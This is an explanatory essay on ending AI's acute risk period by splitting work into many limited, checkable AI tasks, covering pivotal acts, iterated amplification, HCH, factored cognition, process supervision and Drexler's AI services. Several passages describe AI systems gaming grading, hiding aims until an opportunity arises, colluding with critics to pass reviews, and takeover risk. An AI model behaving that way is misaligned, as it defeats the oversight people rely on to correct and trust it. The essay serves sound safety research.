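# Splitting World-Altering Work into Many Limited, Checkable AI Tasks

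## Ending the acute risk period with limited AI systems

In writing on AI safety, the acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that permanently disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. A pivotal act is a deliberate action that ends that period. Some who use these terms think that nobody could carry out a pivotal act soon enough without a very capable AI, and an AI that powerful might itself cause the catastrophe. One proposal is to divide the work among many limited AI calls, each of which a person can check. Researchers disagree about whether the work can be divided this way.

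The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked backwards from the goal of a good long-run future. It argued that people would need a period of stability to work out what such a future should contain, and that the acute risk period had to end first, because irreversible decisions made under the threat of catastrophe within a few decades would probably go badly. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was a new technology developed with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people across most intellectual work. It expected "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks" to be enough. It also wanted developers to give the AGI only the capabilities those tasks required, since every extra capability makes it harder to align the AGI, meaning to get it to do reliably what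 its builders intend.

### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defined the pivotal act on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. A later version of the article, reproduced in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is deliberately narrow because people are tempted to apply the term to anything useful. For example, the article excludes a machine that could tell which statements are provable in standard set theory. The machine would speed up mathematics, which can help alignment research, but it would be only one input among many. A delay of a few years does not qualify by itself either, though it could if somebody had a second plan that needed only those years. Researchers now mostly use the term for acts that end the acute risk period.

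The best-known example is disabling rival hardware, which Yudkowsky calls "burn all GPUs" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by MIRI. GPUs are the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. Yudkowsky does not recommend doing this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would need, and he notes that it would take nanomachines able to find chips all over an uncontrolled world, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. Andrew Critch, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), listed cruder ways a laboratory might use AGI to shut down its rivals: hacking their computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or flooding the media with campaigns to close them by legal means.

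A second example is whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. A commenter on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) suggested using AGI to build fast emulations and then running thousands of copies of the best human thinkers. The Arbital article describes a similar case in which emulated researchers do decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment while far less time passes in the outside world.

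The third option, solving alignment itself, is the closest to what AI laboratories already do. But a method for building safe AI doesn't stop developers who ignore it from building dangerous AI. The solution therefore ends the acute risk period only if everyone capable of building a dangerous AI adopts it, or if somebody uses the resulting AI to stop those who don't.

### The claim that no weak pivotal act exists

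A weak pivotal act would be a pivotal act that an AI too limited to be dangerous could carry out. Yudkowsky calls such an AI passively safe. A sponge is passively safe, whereas a nuclear core stays safe only while people maintain the design properties that keep it from melting down. In *AGI Ruin*, he claims that nobody has named a weak pivotal act because none exist.

GPUs are widespread and algorithms keep improving, so Yudkowsky expects that once the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to within two years. If the leaders all hold back, they only delay the danger. He argues that building a harmless AI that does something pleasant and useful doesn't solve the problem, because the next developer will go ahead regardless. Whoever acts has to do something large enough to stop everyone else, including actors of roughly equal strength who do not want to be stopped.

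People cannot carry out such an act today without AI, so they need a system that works out things they could not work out for themselves. In Yudkowsky's view, a system with that much power over the world is too powerful to be safe without successful alignment, which is the problem the weak act was supposed to avoid.

Yudkowsky rejects two ways around the problem. One is to train an AI on safe tasks that can be repeated millions of times, then use it for the real job. He argues that training cannot include a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so the AI would have to generalise far beyond anything it had practised. The other is to let the AI propose a plan and have people check it before using it. He answers that the plan will rely on facts about the world that the AI has found and the checkers do not know. If they could foresee every effect of the AI's actions, he argues,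 it would be much weaker than they are in that domain.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the anonymous views of eight members of DeepMind's alignment team. The claim that there are no weak pivotal acts was among those they disagreed about most. Those who agreed with it tended to attach a condition, for instance that the act must happen in a single discrete step or must prevent every other AGI from coming into existence. These conditions matter because limited systems have more ways to succeed if the requirements are looser. One dissenter thought there might be engineering solutions that need no highly agentic AI, or no AI at all.

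Critch loosened the idea of a pivotal act the most. He accepted that no weak pivotal act exists, but argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many states and companies could end the danger together through separate steps, which he called a pivotal process. His example was a more secure internet with a network of devices that shut down hardware running rogue AI, with a different institution building each part. He thought this was safer than one laboratory planning to act alone, because such a plan would frighten the others into racing. Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the devices and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers.

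MIRI has moved away from plans that rely on building AGI. It now works for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability and should first enhance human cognition. They still accept the claim about weak acts, and they conclude from it that progress toward smarter-than-human AI should stop.

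### How dividing the work might get round the claim

Yudkowsky's argument concerns a single cognitive system. He argues that a job this large requires a powerful system, and that such a system would be dangerous. Decomposition, which means dividing a task into subtasks and combining their results, would allow a larger job to be done without making any single worker more powerful. An aircraft manufacturer produces airliners that none of its engineers could design alone. Perhaps many AI calls, each too limited to do much harm, could likewise produce something that none could produce separately.

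This also suggests why people have not done the job already. They may lack labour rather than insight, which Yudkowsky takes to be the missing ingredient. People might be able to do every subtask in a project and check every result, but still not have the workforce to finish within two years. An AI could then be indispensable without being cleverer than its reviewers at any point. If the project does require an insight that no reviewer could follow even in pieces, decomposition doesn't help and the dilemma remains in full. I suspect a good part of the disagreement depends on whether people imagine the work as limited by labour or by insight.

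Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher whose proposals include iterated amplification and HCH, schemes for building strong answers out of many short consultations. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expected early transformative AI to do impressive technical projects by training on smaller tasks with short feedback loops, then combining those abilities in large collaborations. These would involve many people at first and become more automated over time. On this account, Yudkowsky's objection about a million failed attempts at nanotechnology does not apply, because nobody trains on "build nanotechnology" itself. Christiano also thought the idea of a pivotal act was misleading. AI could reduce the risk without any single decisive act, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise have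 used to grow.

That is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it falls well short of showing that it works. Christiano says that he states most of his disagreements without argument. Rob Bensinger, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), pointed out that a dangerous goal need not belong to any one AI, because it can emerge from the interaction of several. Having people carry information between the AIs by hand doesn't necessarily help, because they can take part in the system's thinking without understanding where it leads. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, also expects pivotal acts to require new science. A separate objection to dividing the work is that such science needs one mind to hold the whole problem.

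### What "weak" and "checkable" mean

Much of the argument turns on the word "weak", which has at least four senses.

Yudkowsky means that the system is too weak to do anything catastrophic even if it tried. This is the strongest assurance of the four and the hardest to combine with usefulness. It also depends on somebody having estimated the system's ability correctly. MIRI advised keeping capabilities minimal but also warned about this dependence. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than its builders intended.

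A system can also be limited in running time, so that each call ends after a fixed number of steps and keeps nothing for the next. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the length of their action sequences. It argues that developers can recognise and exclude harmful single actions, and that a few actions together are not much riskier, but that nobody can be certain about thousands or millions of optimised actions in a row. The rule is appealing because a regulator can count actions without having to define which states of the world are dangerous. When a project is split into many calls, each call is short, but the project as a whole is a very long sequence. Whether the project is safe by this standard depends on how much the checks between calls interrupt that sequence.

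An AI can also be weak because it knows little about the whole project. If it sees one subtask, but not its purpose or the results of neighbouring subtasks, it has little to base a plan on. Separately, an AI can be limited in its freedom to act if it only returns a document and has no access to the internet, money or machinery. Yudkowsky doubts that this last limit would contain a much smarter system, because it could still influence the world through the text people read.

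A very capable model can be weak in the last three senses while remaining strong in the first. Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher who proposes dividing AI work among separate roles, says explicitly that a division of labour does not imply a division of competence. His architecture describes the roles but leaves open how capable the systems filling them are. In practice, most decomposition schemes likewise limit what a call may do, see and remember, and may well use the best model available. So when someone says that every component of a scheme is weak, it matters whether the components are incapable of harm or merely have little opportunity to do it.

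A result is checkable here if an overseer (a person or a trusted system) can tell whether it is acceptable before anyone uses it, with much less effort than it took to produce. The overseer may check the outcome, such as by loading a bridge to test its design, or the process, such as by going through the design calculations. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues for checking the process, partly because systems learn to game outcome measures, and partly because the outcomes of work such as long-range forecasting and theoretical research can't be measured in time. A pivotal act is an extreme case of this second problem because its outcome occurs only once.

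A result can also be correct and still have bad consequences, and Yudkowsky and Christiano are partly addressing different questions here. Christiano holds that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. Two of the comments from DeepMind's team rejected Yudkowsky's claim about checkable outputs, one of them for this reason. Christiano's argument is a good one about whether a proof holds or a program passes its tests, but Yudkowsky is asking about everything that will follow from an action in the world. He compares this to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the complete design of an air conditioner and still cannot tell why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on physics that nobody yet knows. Decomposition makes it easier to check whether each result is correct, because each result is small. It helps less with checking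 consequences, unless they can be divided in the same way as the work.

### Three tests, and an example

A scheme for ending the acute risk period with limited AI systems must meet three requirements. First, it must be able to do the work, which rules out anything as incapable as a sponge. Second, the scheme as a whole and each of its parts must stay safe. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the researcher davidad set a reasonable standard for this: the AI system should help end the period without adding catastrophic risks worse than the present ones. Third, the scheme must finish before a less careful rival builds something dangerous. Yudkowsky's estimates of the time available range from six months to three years.

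Improving a scheme on one test can make it worse on another. More checking makes a scheme safer but slower. Giving each call more context makes the work easier but also gives the call more information to plan with. A single AGI with free access to everything might do well on ability and speed, but the objection to it is safety, the second test.

Suppose a laboratory wants a worked-out method for aligning AI far more capable than people, and divides the research into one million subtasks. A subtask might be to prove a lemma, write and test a piece of code, look for a flaw in a proposed experiment, or compare two results and recommend one. A single AI call does each subtask: it receives instructions and any attached material, returns a document, and ends. One qualified reviewer can check any document in half an hour, and nothing passes to the next call until a reviewer has approved it.

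The reviewing alone would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. A thousand reviewers could finish it in three months if every subtask were ready at the start, but most won't be, because many depend on the results of others. An integrator, which may be a person, a team or another AI, also has to decide what the subtasks are, reconcile conflicting results, and judge whether the assembled method is sound. That final judgement is the only work in the programme that can't obviously be cut down to half an hour.

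## The case for amplification and factored cognition

In the example of the million subtasks, the integrator's final judgement was the part that couldn't obviously be split into half-hour pieces. Christiano proposes splitting it by having whoever judges the whole ask assistants about parts of it, and having those assistants ask their own assistants about smaller parts. Iterated amplification is the training method that turns this slow process into a model fast enough to use. Factored cognition is the broader idea of solving hard thinking tasks by repeatedly splitting them into small, self-contained pieces.

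### How iterated amplification works

Ajeya Cotra summarised the method in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, using a personal assistant as the example. A developer could train an AI to make its clients as satisfied as possible. The AI might become very good at the job, but it would learn to raise whatever the satisfaction measure picks up, which isn't quite what the clients want. Alternatively, the developer could train it to copy a human assistant. That is safer, but it gives the AI no way of becoming much better than the person it copies. Iterated amplification tries to get beyond human ability while still relying on copying:

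1. A person, H, trains a first model, A0, to do an assistant's tasks the way H does them.
2. H then does the job with the help of many copies of A0. One copy finds a time for a weekly meeting, another balances the client's budget, and H combines the results. Cotra calls this combined system Amplify(H, A0). It is slower and more expensive than A0 alone, but it makes better decisions.
3. The developers train a new model, A1, to give the answers of Amplify(H, A0) directly. This step is called distillation.
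4. H goes back to work with copies of A1. Amplify(H, A1) is better again, so the developers train A2 to imitate it, and so on.

Suppose A0 is useless, H consults two copies in every round, and the imitation is perfect. A1 then does the work of one person, A2 of three people, and A3 of seven. A*n* does the work of 2^*n* − 1 people. After twenty rounds, the model does the work of just over a million people, although each round involves only H and two copies.

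DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way. Its neural network suggested moves, a search procedure used those suggestions to look further ahead and find better moves, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices. But Go's rules determine who won, whereas amplification has no such external score, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The only standard for a good answer is how H divides the question and weighs the replies, so the method needs a person.

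Cotra names three conditions for success. First, distillation must not introduce goals that H doesn't share. Second, combining copies must not introduce such goals either. Third, at least some people, given unlimited time and memory and assistants as capable as themselves, must be able to solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. This third condition is an extremely strong assumption. A plan to end the acute risk period could rely on a much weaker one, since the assisted people would only have to be good enough for one particular project.

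Christiano and colleagues explain that training discards the tree of questions, and that the finished model may learn to treat a problem as a whole. They regard this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient. But A20 is then a single powerful system, and people have inspected only the process that produced its training examples, not its own reasoning. A developer who wants inspectable steps at the time of use has to keep running the tree and pay for the computation.

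### HCH and a worked question

Christiano defined the ideal version of the tree in 2016 and called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with access to a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had access to the machine. The person can therefore consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without limit. Christiano proposed HCH as a precise definition of what someone would conclude after ideal reflection.

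Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) connects HCH to training. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a person who answers questions with access to a model M. The simplest form of iterated amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). If M ever gave exactly the same answers as Amp(M), further training would change nothing, and M would be HCH. Real training can only approximate this, and how hard a problem HCH itself could solve is a separate question.

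Christiano and colleagues illustrate the questions with a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. H first asks three subquestions: how useful each design is, what each costs in total, and what could go wrong with each. The copy of H that receives the question about usefulness divides it again, asking which groups of passengers each design serves well or badly, how much capacity each has compared with likely demand, and how fast and reliable each would be.

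To see how answers are passed back up, suppose the designs are a tram line and a network of express buses. The copy working on capacity finds that 5,000 people travel the route in the busiest hour, a number growing by 2% a year. The buses can carry 5,500 an hour and the trams 9,000, so it reports that the buses would be full in about five years and the trams in about thirty. The copy that asked the question never sees the passenger counts. It combines this answer with two others, that the trams are quicker and that the buses reach two poor districts the tram line misses. It then reports that the tram line is more useful to everyone except the residents of those districts.

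H receives that report along with those on cost and risk, and has to decide how much the two districts should count against faster journeys for everybody else. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn value judgements like this from the way people combine answers, while it learns to forecast passenger numbers.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people can do any hard thinking task by dividing it until each piece is small enough for someone who knows little about the whole to do. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, made the hypothesis its main subject. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes the pieces as "small, mostly context-free" and says the people supervising them don't need to know the big picture.

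Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. With fifteen minutes and a computer, a person can answer many questions but cannot learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose that person has 100 assistants, each a copy of them with its own fifteen minutes, who work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each assistant also has 100 assistants, and so on. With three levels of assistants, the tree contains 1,010,101 workers, who put in about 250,000 hours in total. That is roughly 126 years of work at 2,000 hours a year, although no worker spends more than fifteen minutes on it.

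Ought wanted the tasks short for two main reasons. First, short tasks make it practical to collect training data. Researchers can record many people spending fifteen minutes on a small question, but they can't collect a million examples of people completing ten-year research programmes. Second, short tasks make the work easier to inspect. A worker who stays on a project for years builds up knowledge and intentions that nobody else can see. If every worker stops after fifteen minutes, anything that influences the next step has to be in a message that an overseer can read.

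Christiano and colleagues support the hypothesis by pointing to human organisations, which often do much better than any individual. They think copies of one model should be easier to coordinate than people are, because the copies have no careers or rivalries to manage. The copies can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. Even a very wasteful division of labour can work. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still good enough to train a better model, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

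This last argument is the best reply to the objection that dividing work among a group is wasteful, as it often is in committees. But it depends on distillation, because a laboratory that runs the tree itself, so that people can check the steps, incurs all the waste. It also depends on the small gains continuing in every round, and an arrangement that helps with easy questions may stop helping with hard ones.

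Ought was interested in hard cases, including puzzles that people solve only after sleeping on them and exercises from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches such an exercise has spent weeks forming concepts and habits that are hard to put into words. A tree of workers with fifteen minutes each would have to write those concepts and habits down, and Stuhlmüller said in 2018 that it wasn't clear to him how they would do it.

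### Supervising the process

By 2022 Ought was presenting the same idea as a choice between two ways of building AI. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun distinguish outcome-based systems, whose developers adjust every part according to the final result, from process-based systems, whose developers divide the task into understandable steps and supervise each one directly.

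Their main example is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system first clarifies what kind of supplement and what benefit the person means, then searches for studies. It checks whether each study addresses the question, has subjects who resemble the person, is a randomised trial or a review of such trials, and has an acceptably low risk of bias. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none are left, it relaxes the question and searches again. Someone can check each of these answers against the study in a few minutes. Checking the outcome instead would mean waiting to see how the supplements affected the person, and one person's result would be weak evidence.

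Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it, even though nobody had launched anything very similar. The planners of a pivotal act would need the same kind of confidence.

Most real systems will probably mix the two approaches. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes a business adviser that imitates decisions a human supervisor would judge good in advance, but uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among several that look equally good. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that such mixtures will drift towards optimizing for outcomes. Developers can nearly always improve a system on some overall measure by tuning all its parts together, and after enough tuning the parts no longer do the jobs their names suggest. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole have already replaced more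 structured ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun think that rejecting changes that make a process-based system harder to understand might protect it, but they concede that this protection looks much weaker than the pressure to improve overall performance.

The most encouraging result comes from OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which found that a model trained on judgements of each step in a mathematical solution was much more reliable at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. OpenAI did not know how far this would generalise, and steps in school and competition mathematics are unusually easy to mark right or wrong. A single model also wrote each solution from start to finish, so the result supports checking steps more than it supports dividing them among workers who cannot see the whole.

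### Why the combined system might be safe

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky objected that trustworthy parts do not guarantee a trustworthy whole. Christiano agreed, but argued that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search through many possible behaviours and keep whatever scores best on some measure. If the measure differs from what people want, the search will tend to find behaviours that exploit the difference. Christiano therefore proposed to build weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding those pressures, and repeat.

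Yudkowsky rejected the scheme overall but was excited by one part of it, the idea of an AI that exactly imitates a trustworthy person. Anyone can test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is far harder to establish that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. Training an AI to pass the test gives no protection against such hidden behavior. An exact imitation would avoid the problem because it would write only the kind of program that the person would write.

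Christiano, however, did not think exact imitation was plausible, so he planned to use the amplified system as the overseer instead. Since it contains many copies of the current model, it should be smarter than the next model at the start of that model's training, and it could examine the new model's internal workings for signs of unwanted aims. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which a model was most likely to behave badly. He called both the examination and the search hard problems, and the plan also assumes that amplification works. He wanted the agents to learn to be helpful and to keep the user in control, a fairly modest goal that he hoped would tolerate small errors better than trying to teach them human values in full.

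The weakest point is the requirement to combine agents without adding pressure. A team of harmless agents that gets stuck on a design could generate ten thousand candidates and keep the one that reviewers rate highest. Each agent would have behaved sensibly, but together they would have built a search for designs that impress reviewers. Christiano accepted that aligned agents could do this, and that his scheme would work only if they could become more capable in some other way. He thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky was really about how far people can decompose cognitive work, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

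Training raises a similar difficulty. Christiano guessed in 2016 that a model that only predicts the answers of an HCH tree would probably be less capable than the underlying technology allows. A model trained to get the best possible evaluation from the assisted person could probably reach that level. But such a model would be pursuing a high score, which the safety argument relied on avoiding, so its safety would depend on how well the overseer can inspect it.

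### The first machine-learning trials

OpenAI announced iterated amplification in October 2018 in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, which described the idea as "in its very early stages". That was fair, since Christiano and colleagues had tried it on five small computational problems. One was finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. In another, the model received a shuffling rule for 64 items and had to say where an item would end up after the rule had been applied up to 63 times. This problem divides neatly into smaller ones. One can find where an item goes after twenty shuffles by asking where it goes after ten, then where an item starting from that position goes after ten more.

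A short program, rather than a person, played the role of H and supplied the subquestions. A second model learned to imitate the program so that the researchers could call on the program less often. The main model began by answering at random and never received the correct answers to the hard questions. It first learned to answer the questions that H could answer without help, then the ones that H could answer using those, and so on.

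It learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions from the expert, depending on the problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This showed that the loop could be stable, and that a model could learn to solve problems from an expert who knew only how to divide them. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the experiment didn't test whether people can divide interesting problems. They had picked problems whose decomposition they could write down in a few lines.

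The second trial used real people and a much messier task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time, but the training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so a fixed procedure cut each book into chunks. The model summarised the chunks, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. At each level it also saw as many of the preceding summaries as would fit.

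People wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. They judged each attempt only against the text the model had been given for that step, so they didn't have to read the book. Without the tree, each judgement would have cost over fifty times as much. People could give useful feedback on work too long for them to check directly, which is the clearest demonstration so far of the practical benefit Christiano and Stuhlmüller had promised.

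For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which were in GPT-3's training data, and paid two people to read each one. They gave 6 out of 7 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries, and 5 out of 7 to more than 15%. On average the summaries were still much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events. They also scored lower than the model's work on the individual steps, because mistakes at each level carried into the final summary.

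Some of the errors came directly from dividing the book. Given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, the model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues also mentioned mystery novels, in which an early detail becomes important much later, and slowly growing love or resentment, which may appear only in hints too slight for any chapter summary to include. They suggested that a model might do better if it learned how to divide a book, but doubted that this would fix every such problem. Neither trial tested the harder question of whether a tree of subtasks can also discover a good decomposition, since one used hand-written rules and the other cut up text in a fixed way.

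### What became of the programme

Ought spent its first years on experiments with people. In one, programmers worked on puzzles in relay, and in another, participants judged single steps of an argument. It then moved towards a product. In December 2020, according to the topic page *Ought* on the forum LessWrong, it invited users to test a research assistant built on GPT-3. This became Elicit, which searches scientific papers and extracts answers from them. Such a system can, for example, judge whether a study was double-blind by checking whether each paragraph mentions a placebo. By August 2022 about 10,000 people were using Elicit each month. When asked that month who else was still studying factored cognition, Ought could name only a few interested researchers.

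Its later technical work was also more practical. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes how a developer starts with a crude way of answering questions about scientific papers, compares the results with correct answers, finds the step that failed, and divides or repairs it. The human developer designs the tree and leaves only occasional choices to the model. Most of the improvement came from helping the model make better use of long documents. Later models can read a whole novel in one call, which removes much of that reason for dividing the work. The idea of judging each step in advance has lasted better. An update to *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes that researchers have also known it as MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", since January 2025.

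Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that began with theoretical questions. The main one was how to make a model report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. Any overseer in an amplification scheme would need a solution to that problem. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 he was leading the Alignment Research Center and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

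That month he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. The two speakers complained that current training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading, problems that amplification was meant to avoid.

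In an interview a few days later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought no single current approach had more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, and hoped AI systems would find a solution while they were rapidly becoming more capable. People would then have very little time to check alignment research they could not have produced themselves and decide whether to trust it.

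## The case for many specialised AI services

In iterated amplification, every worker in the tree is the same person, or a model that imitates that person. Eric Drexler starts instead from how firms and laboratories do hard things, by giving different jobs to different specialists. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that advanced AI could develop the same way, as a growing collection of services that people combine as needed. If so, nobody would have to build a single general agent to get the benefits of general intelligence.

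### What a service is

A service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Drexler's standard example is translation. Knowing chemistry helps a system translate chemistry textbooks, and understanding people helps it translate novels, so the ideal translator might know more about the world than any human. But its job ends once it has taken in a text and returned the translation. Drexler argues that developers who optimise such a system for quality and efficiency will push it to spend its computation on translating, because anything else is waste. A system can therefore be superintelligent without being an agent, which is roughly something that plans and acts in the world to pursue goals. Some services, such as driving a car, require agents, and Drexler does not object to such agents as long as the job is bounded.

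No single service has to be general. The generality comes from the whole collection, and above all from services that develop new services. If a client wants something that nobody offers yet, one service interprets the request, and others suggest how to build, train and test the system and monitor it in use. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

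The same process can improve AI itself. AI research consists of tasks such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and laying out chips, and developers can automate these one at a time. Progress then accelerates without any system rewriting itself. Drexler thinks this basic research could run fast with little supervision, since a better algorithm doesn't affect the world until somebody applies it. He wants people to guide applications much more closely, and regards that guidance as part of finding out what people want. Lightly supervised research is a large exception in a plan built on checkable tasks, because people would check the fastest-moving work least.

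People also keep the strategic decisions. Drexler expects soldiers and traders to hand split-second choices to machines, because whoever waits for a human loses. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can equally well offer people a set of excellent options. In his talk, he gave the example of a military commander who would not want an AI to guess how many civilian deaths were acceptable, and would instead ask for several plans with different trade-offs between the effect on the enemy, the harm to civilians and the reaction abroad.

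### One engineering project

Suppose a group of governments wants a sealed monitor that attaches to the chips in data centres and reports how much computation goes into training AI, without revealing the owners' code. Drexler's 2019 report describes how AI services might handle the design work. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his January 2025 article, divides any large project into proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing.

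A conversational service first asks the officials what they need, such as how long the seal must withstand a well-equipped thief. A second service turns the answers into specifications that require the monitor to cost under $200 per chip, slow the chip by less than 1%, and send an alarm within an hour if anyone opens the case.

Several generative models then propose competing designs, drawing on a library of earlier ones. They might produce 500 designs. Simulators score these against the specifications, and the project discards nearly all of them. Separate critics search the rest for flaws. One looks for ways to fake a reading, and another for trade secrets that the reports might leak. A model trained to predict people's objections flags a design that would put cameras in employees' offices.

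The officials see five designs. One is cheap, but a skilled engineer could defeat it in a week. Another is very hard to defeat but reveals more about the owner's work. AI advisers explain the differences, and the officials choose a design.

Specialised systems carry out the plan, handling the circuits, the casing, the software and the manufacturing, each with its own budget and deadline. Other systems compare spending and test results with the plan and report to the officials, who revise the plan. Drexler thinks the classic worry about an AI that resists correction does not arise here, because any sensible plan already includes arrangements for changing it.

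No component in this project has the job of steering the world towards some preferred state. Drexler expects competition among components to keep it that way, because a component that puts effort into anything outside its task will be less efficient, and developers will replace it. This argument is convincing when the wasted effort is large enough to measure, but a system with a hidden aim might put almost no effort into it until a good opportunity arose.

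The components might also collude, with the critics approving whatever the proposers propose. Drexler uses elementary game theory to argue that collusion is hardest when it needs many participants, any one of them can expose it, and they have different training, opposed objectives, few channels of communication and no memory of earlier rounds. Engineers have reason to prefer this arrangement even apart from the risk of collusion, because a critic is more useful if it does not share the designer's blind spots. Drexler concludes that people can get trustworthy answers from systems they don't individually trust.

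The argument depends heavily on that diversity. A laboratory's simplest option is to fill every role with copies of its best model, each given different instructions. Those copies would share a training history, which Drexler himself lists among the conditions that favour collusion.

### How it differs from HCH

HCH is supposed to be safe because every step is something a trusted person might have done. Drexler instead relies for safety on the structure of the task, limits on resources and competition between components, so he does not need to keep each component at or below human level. For example, the AI component that designs circuits in the monitor project could be far better than any human engineer.

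Each step is then no longer limited by what a human worker can do, but this also changes how the work can be checked. A reviewer can follow an HCH tree line by line, whereas a superhuman designer may produce a circuit that no reviewer understands. The officials would then depend on tests and other superhuman systems to find its flaws. Yudkowsky's objection that a powerful AI's plan will rely on facts its checkers don't know applies directly, and Drexler's only real reply is to use rival critics.

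Drexler disputes the dilemma's claim that any system capable of catastrophe must behave like a single mind with aims of its own. He does not offer a weak pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense, since the collection of services could easily cause a catastrophe if somebody directed it to.

### After large language models

Drexler finished the report just before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and he imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs. Developers instead built foundation models, which learn from very broad data and which people then adapt to thousands of uses. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, still accepted much of Drexler's picture but named foundation models as the main omission. A commenter on that post went further and argued that AI was heading towards one huge system that acts as a unit. By 2023, Drexler accepted that general agents might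 be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

Language models also suited Drexler's scheme in some ways. *The Open Agency Model* points out that a language model can produce many different plans on request, most of which the user discards. The goal comes from the prompt, so the model has no reason to defend it. The plan has to be written clearly enough for another system to carry out, and critics can reject one that is badly explained. A single general model could fill every role, which answers the objection that the scheme predicted the wrong kind of AI but does not solve the problem of diversity.

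By June 2025 Drexler was arguing in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that generality was itself becoming a speciality, with a broad model interpreting the request and passing the detailed work to narrower ones. Small specialised models are economically attractive because the computation needed for training rises roughly with the square of a model's size. The computation that trains one model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) could instead train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 of 5 billion. Drexler thought the main obstacles to using specialists had been the need for expert help in training them and the difficulty of coordinating them, and that AI was removing both.

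The same article concedes that a model specialising in orchestration could direct enormous resources while having little ability of its own. A monitor that looked only for capable components would miss such a model. Drexler also expects models to stop exchanging text and start passing each other their internal numerical representations, within architectures that AI systems design. That would be more efficient, but it would remove much of the readability that *The Open Agency Model* relied on. He argues that specialised components would still be comprehensible even if nobody understood what they could do together.

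In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes intelligence as a resource that people can apply through structured work. He thinks this means people don't have to choose between limiting AI's capability and relying on its alignment, because no single component has to be reliable.

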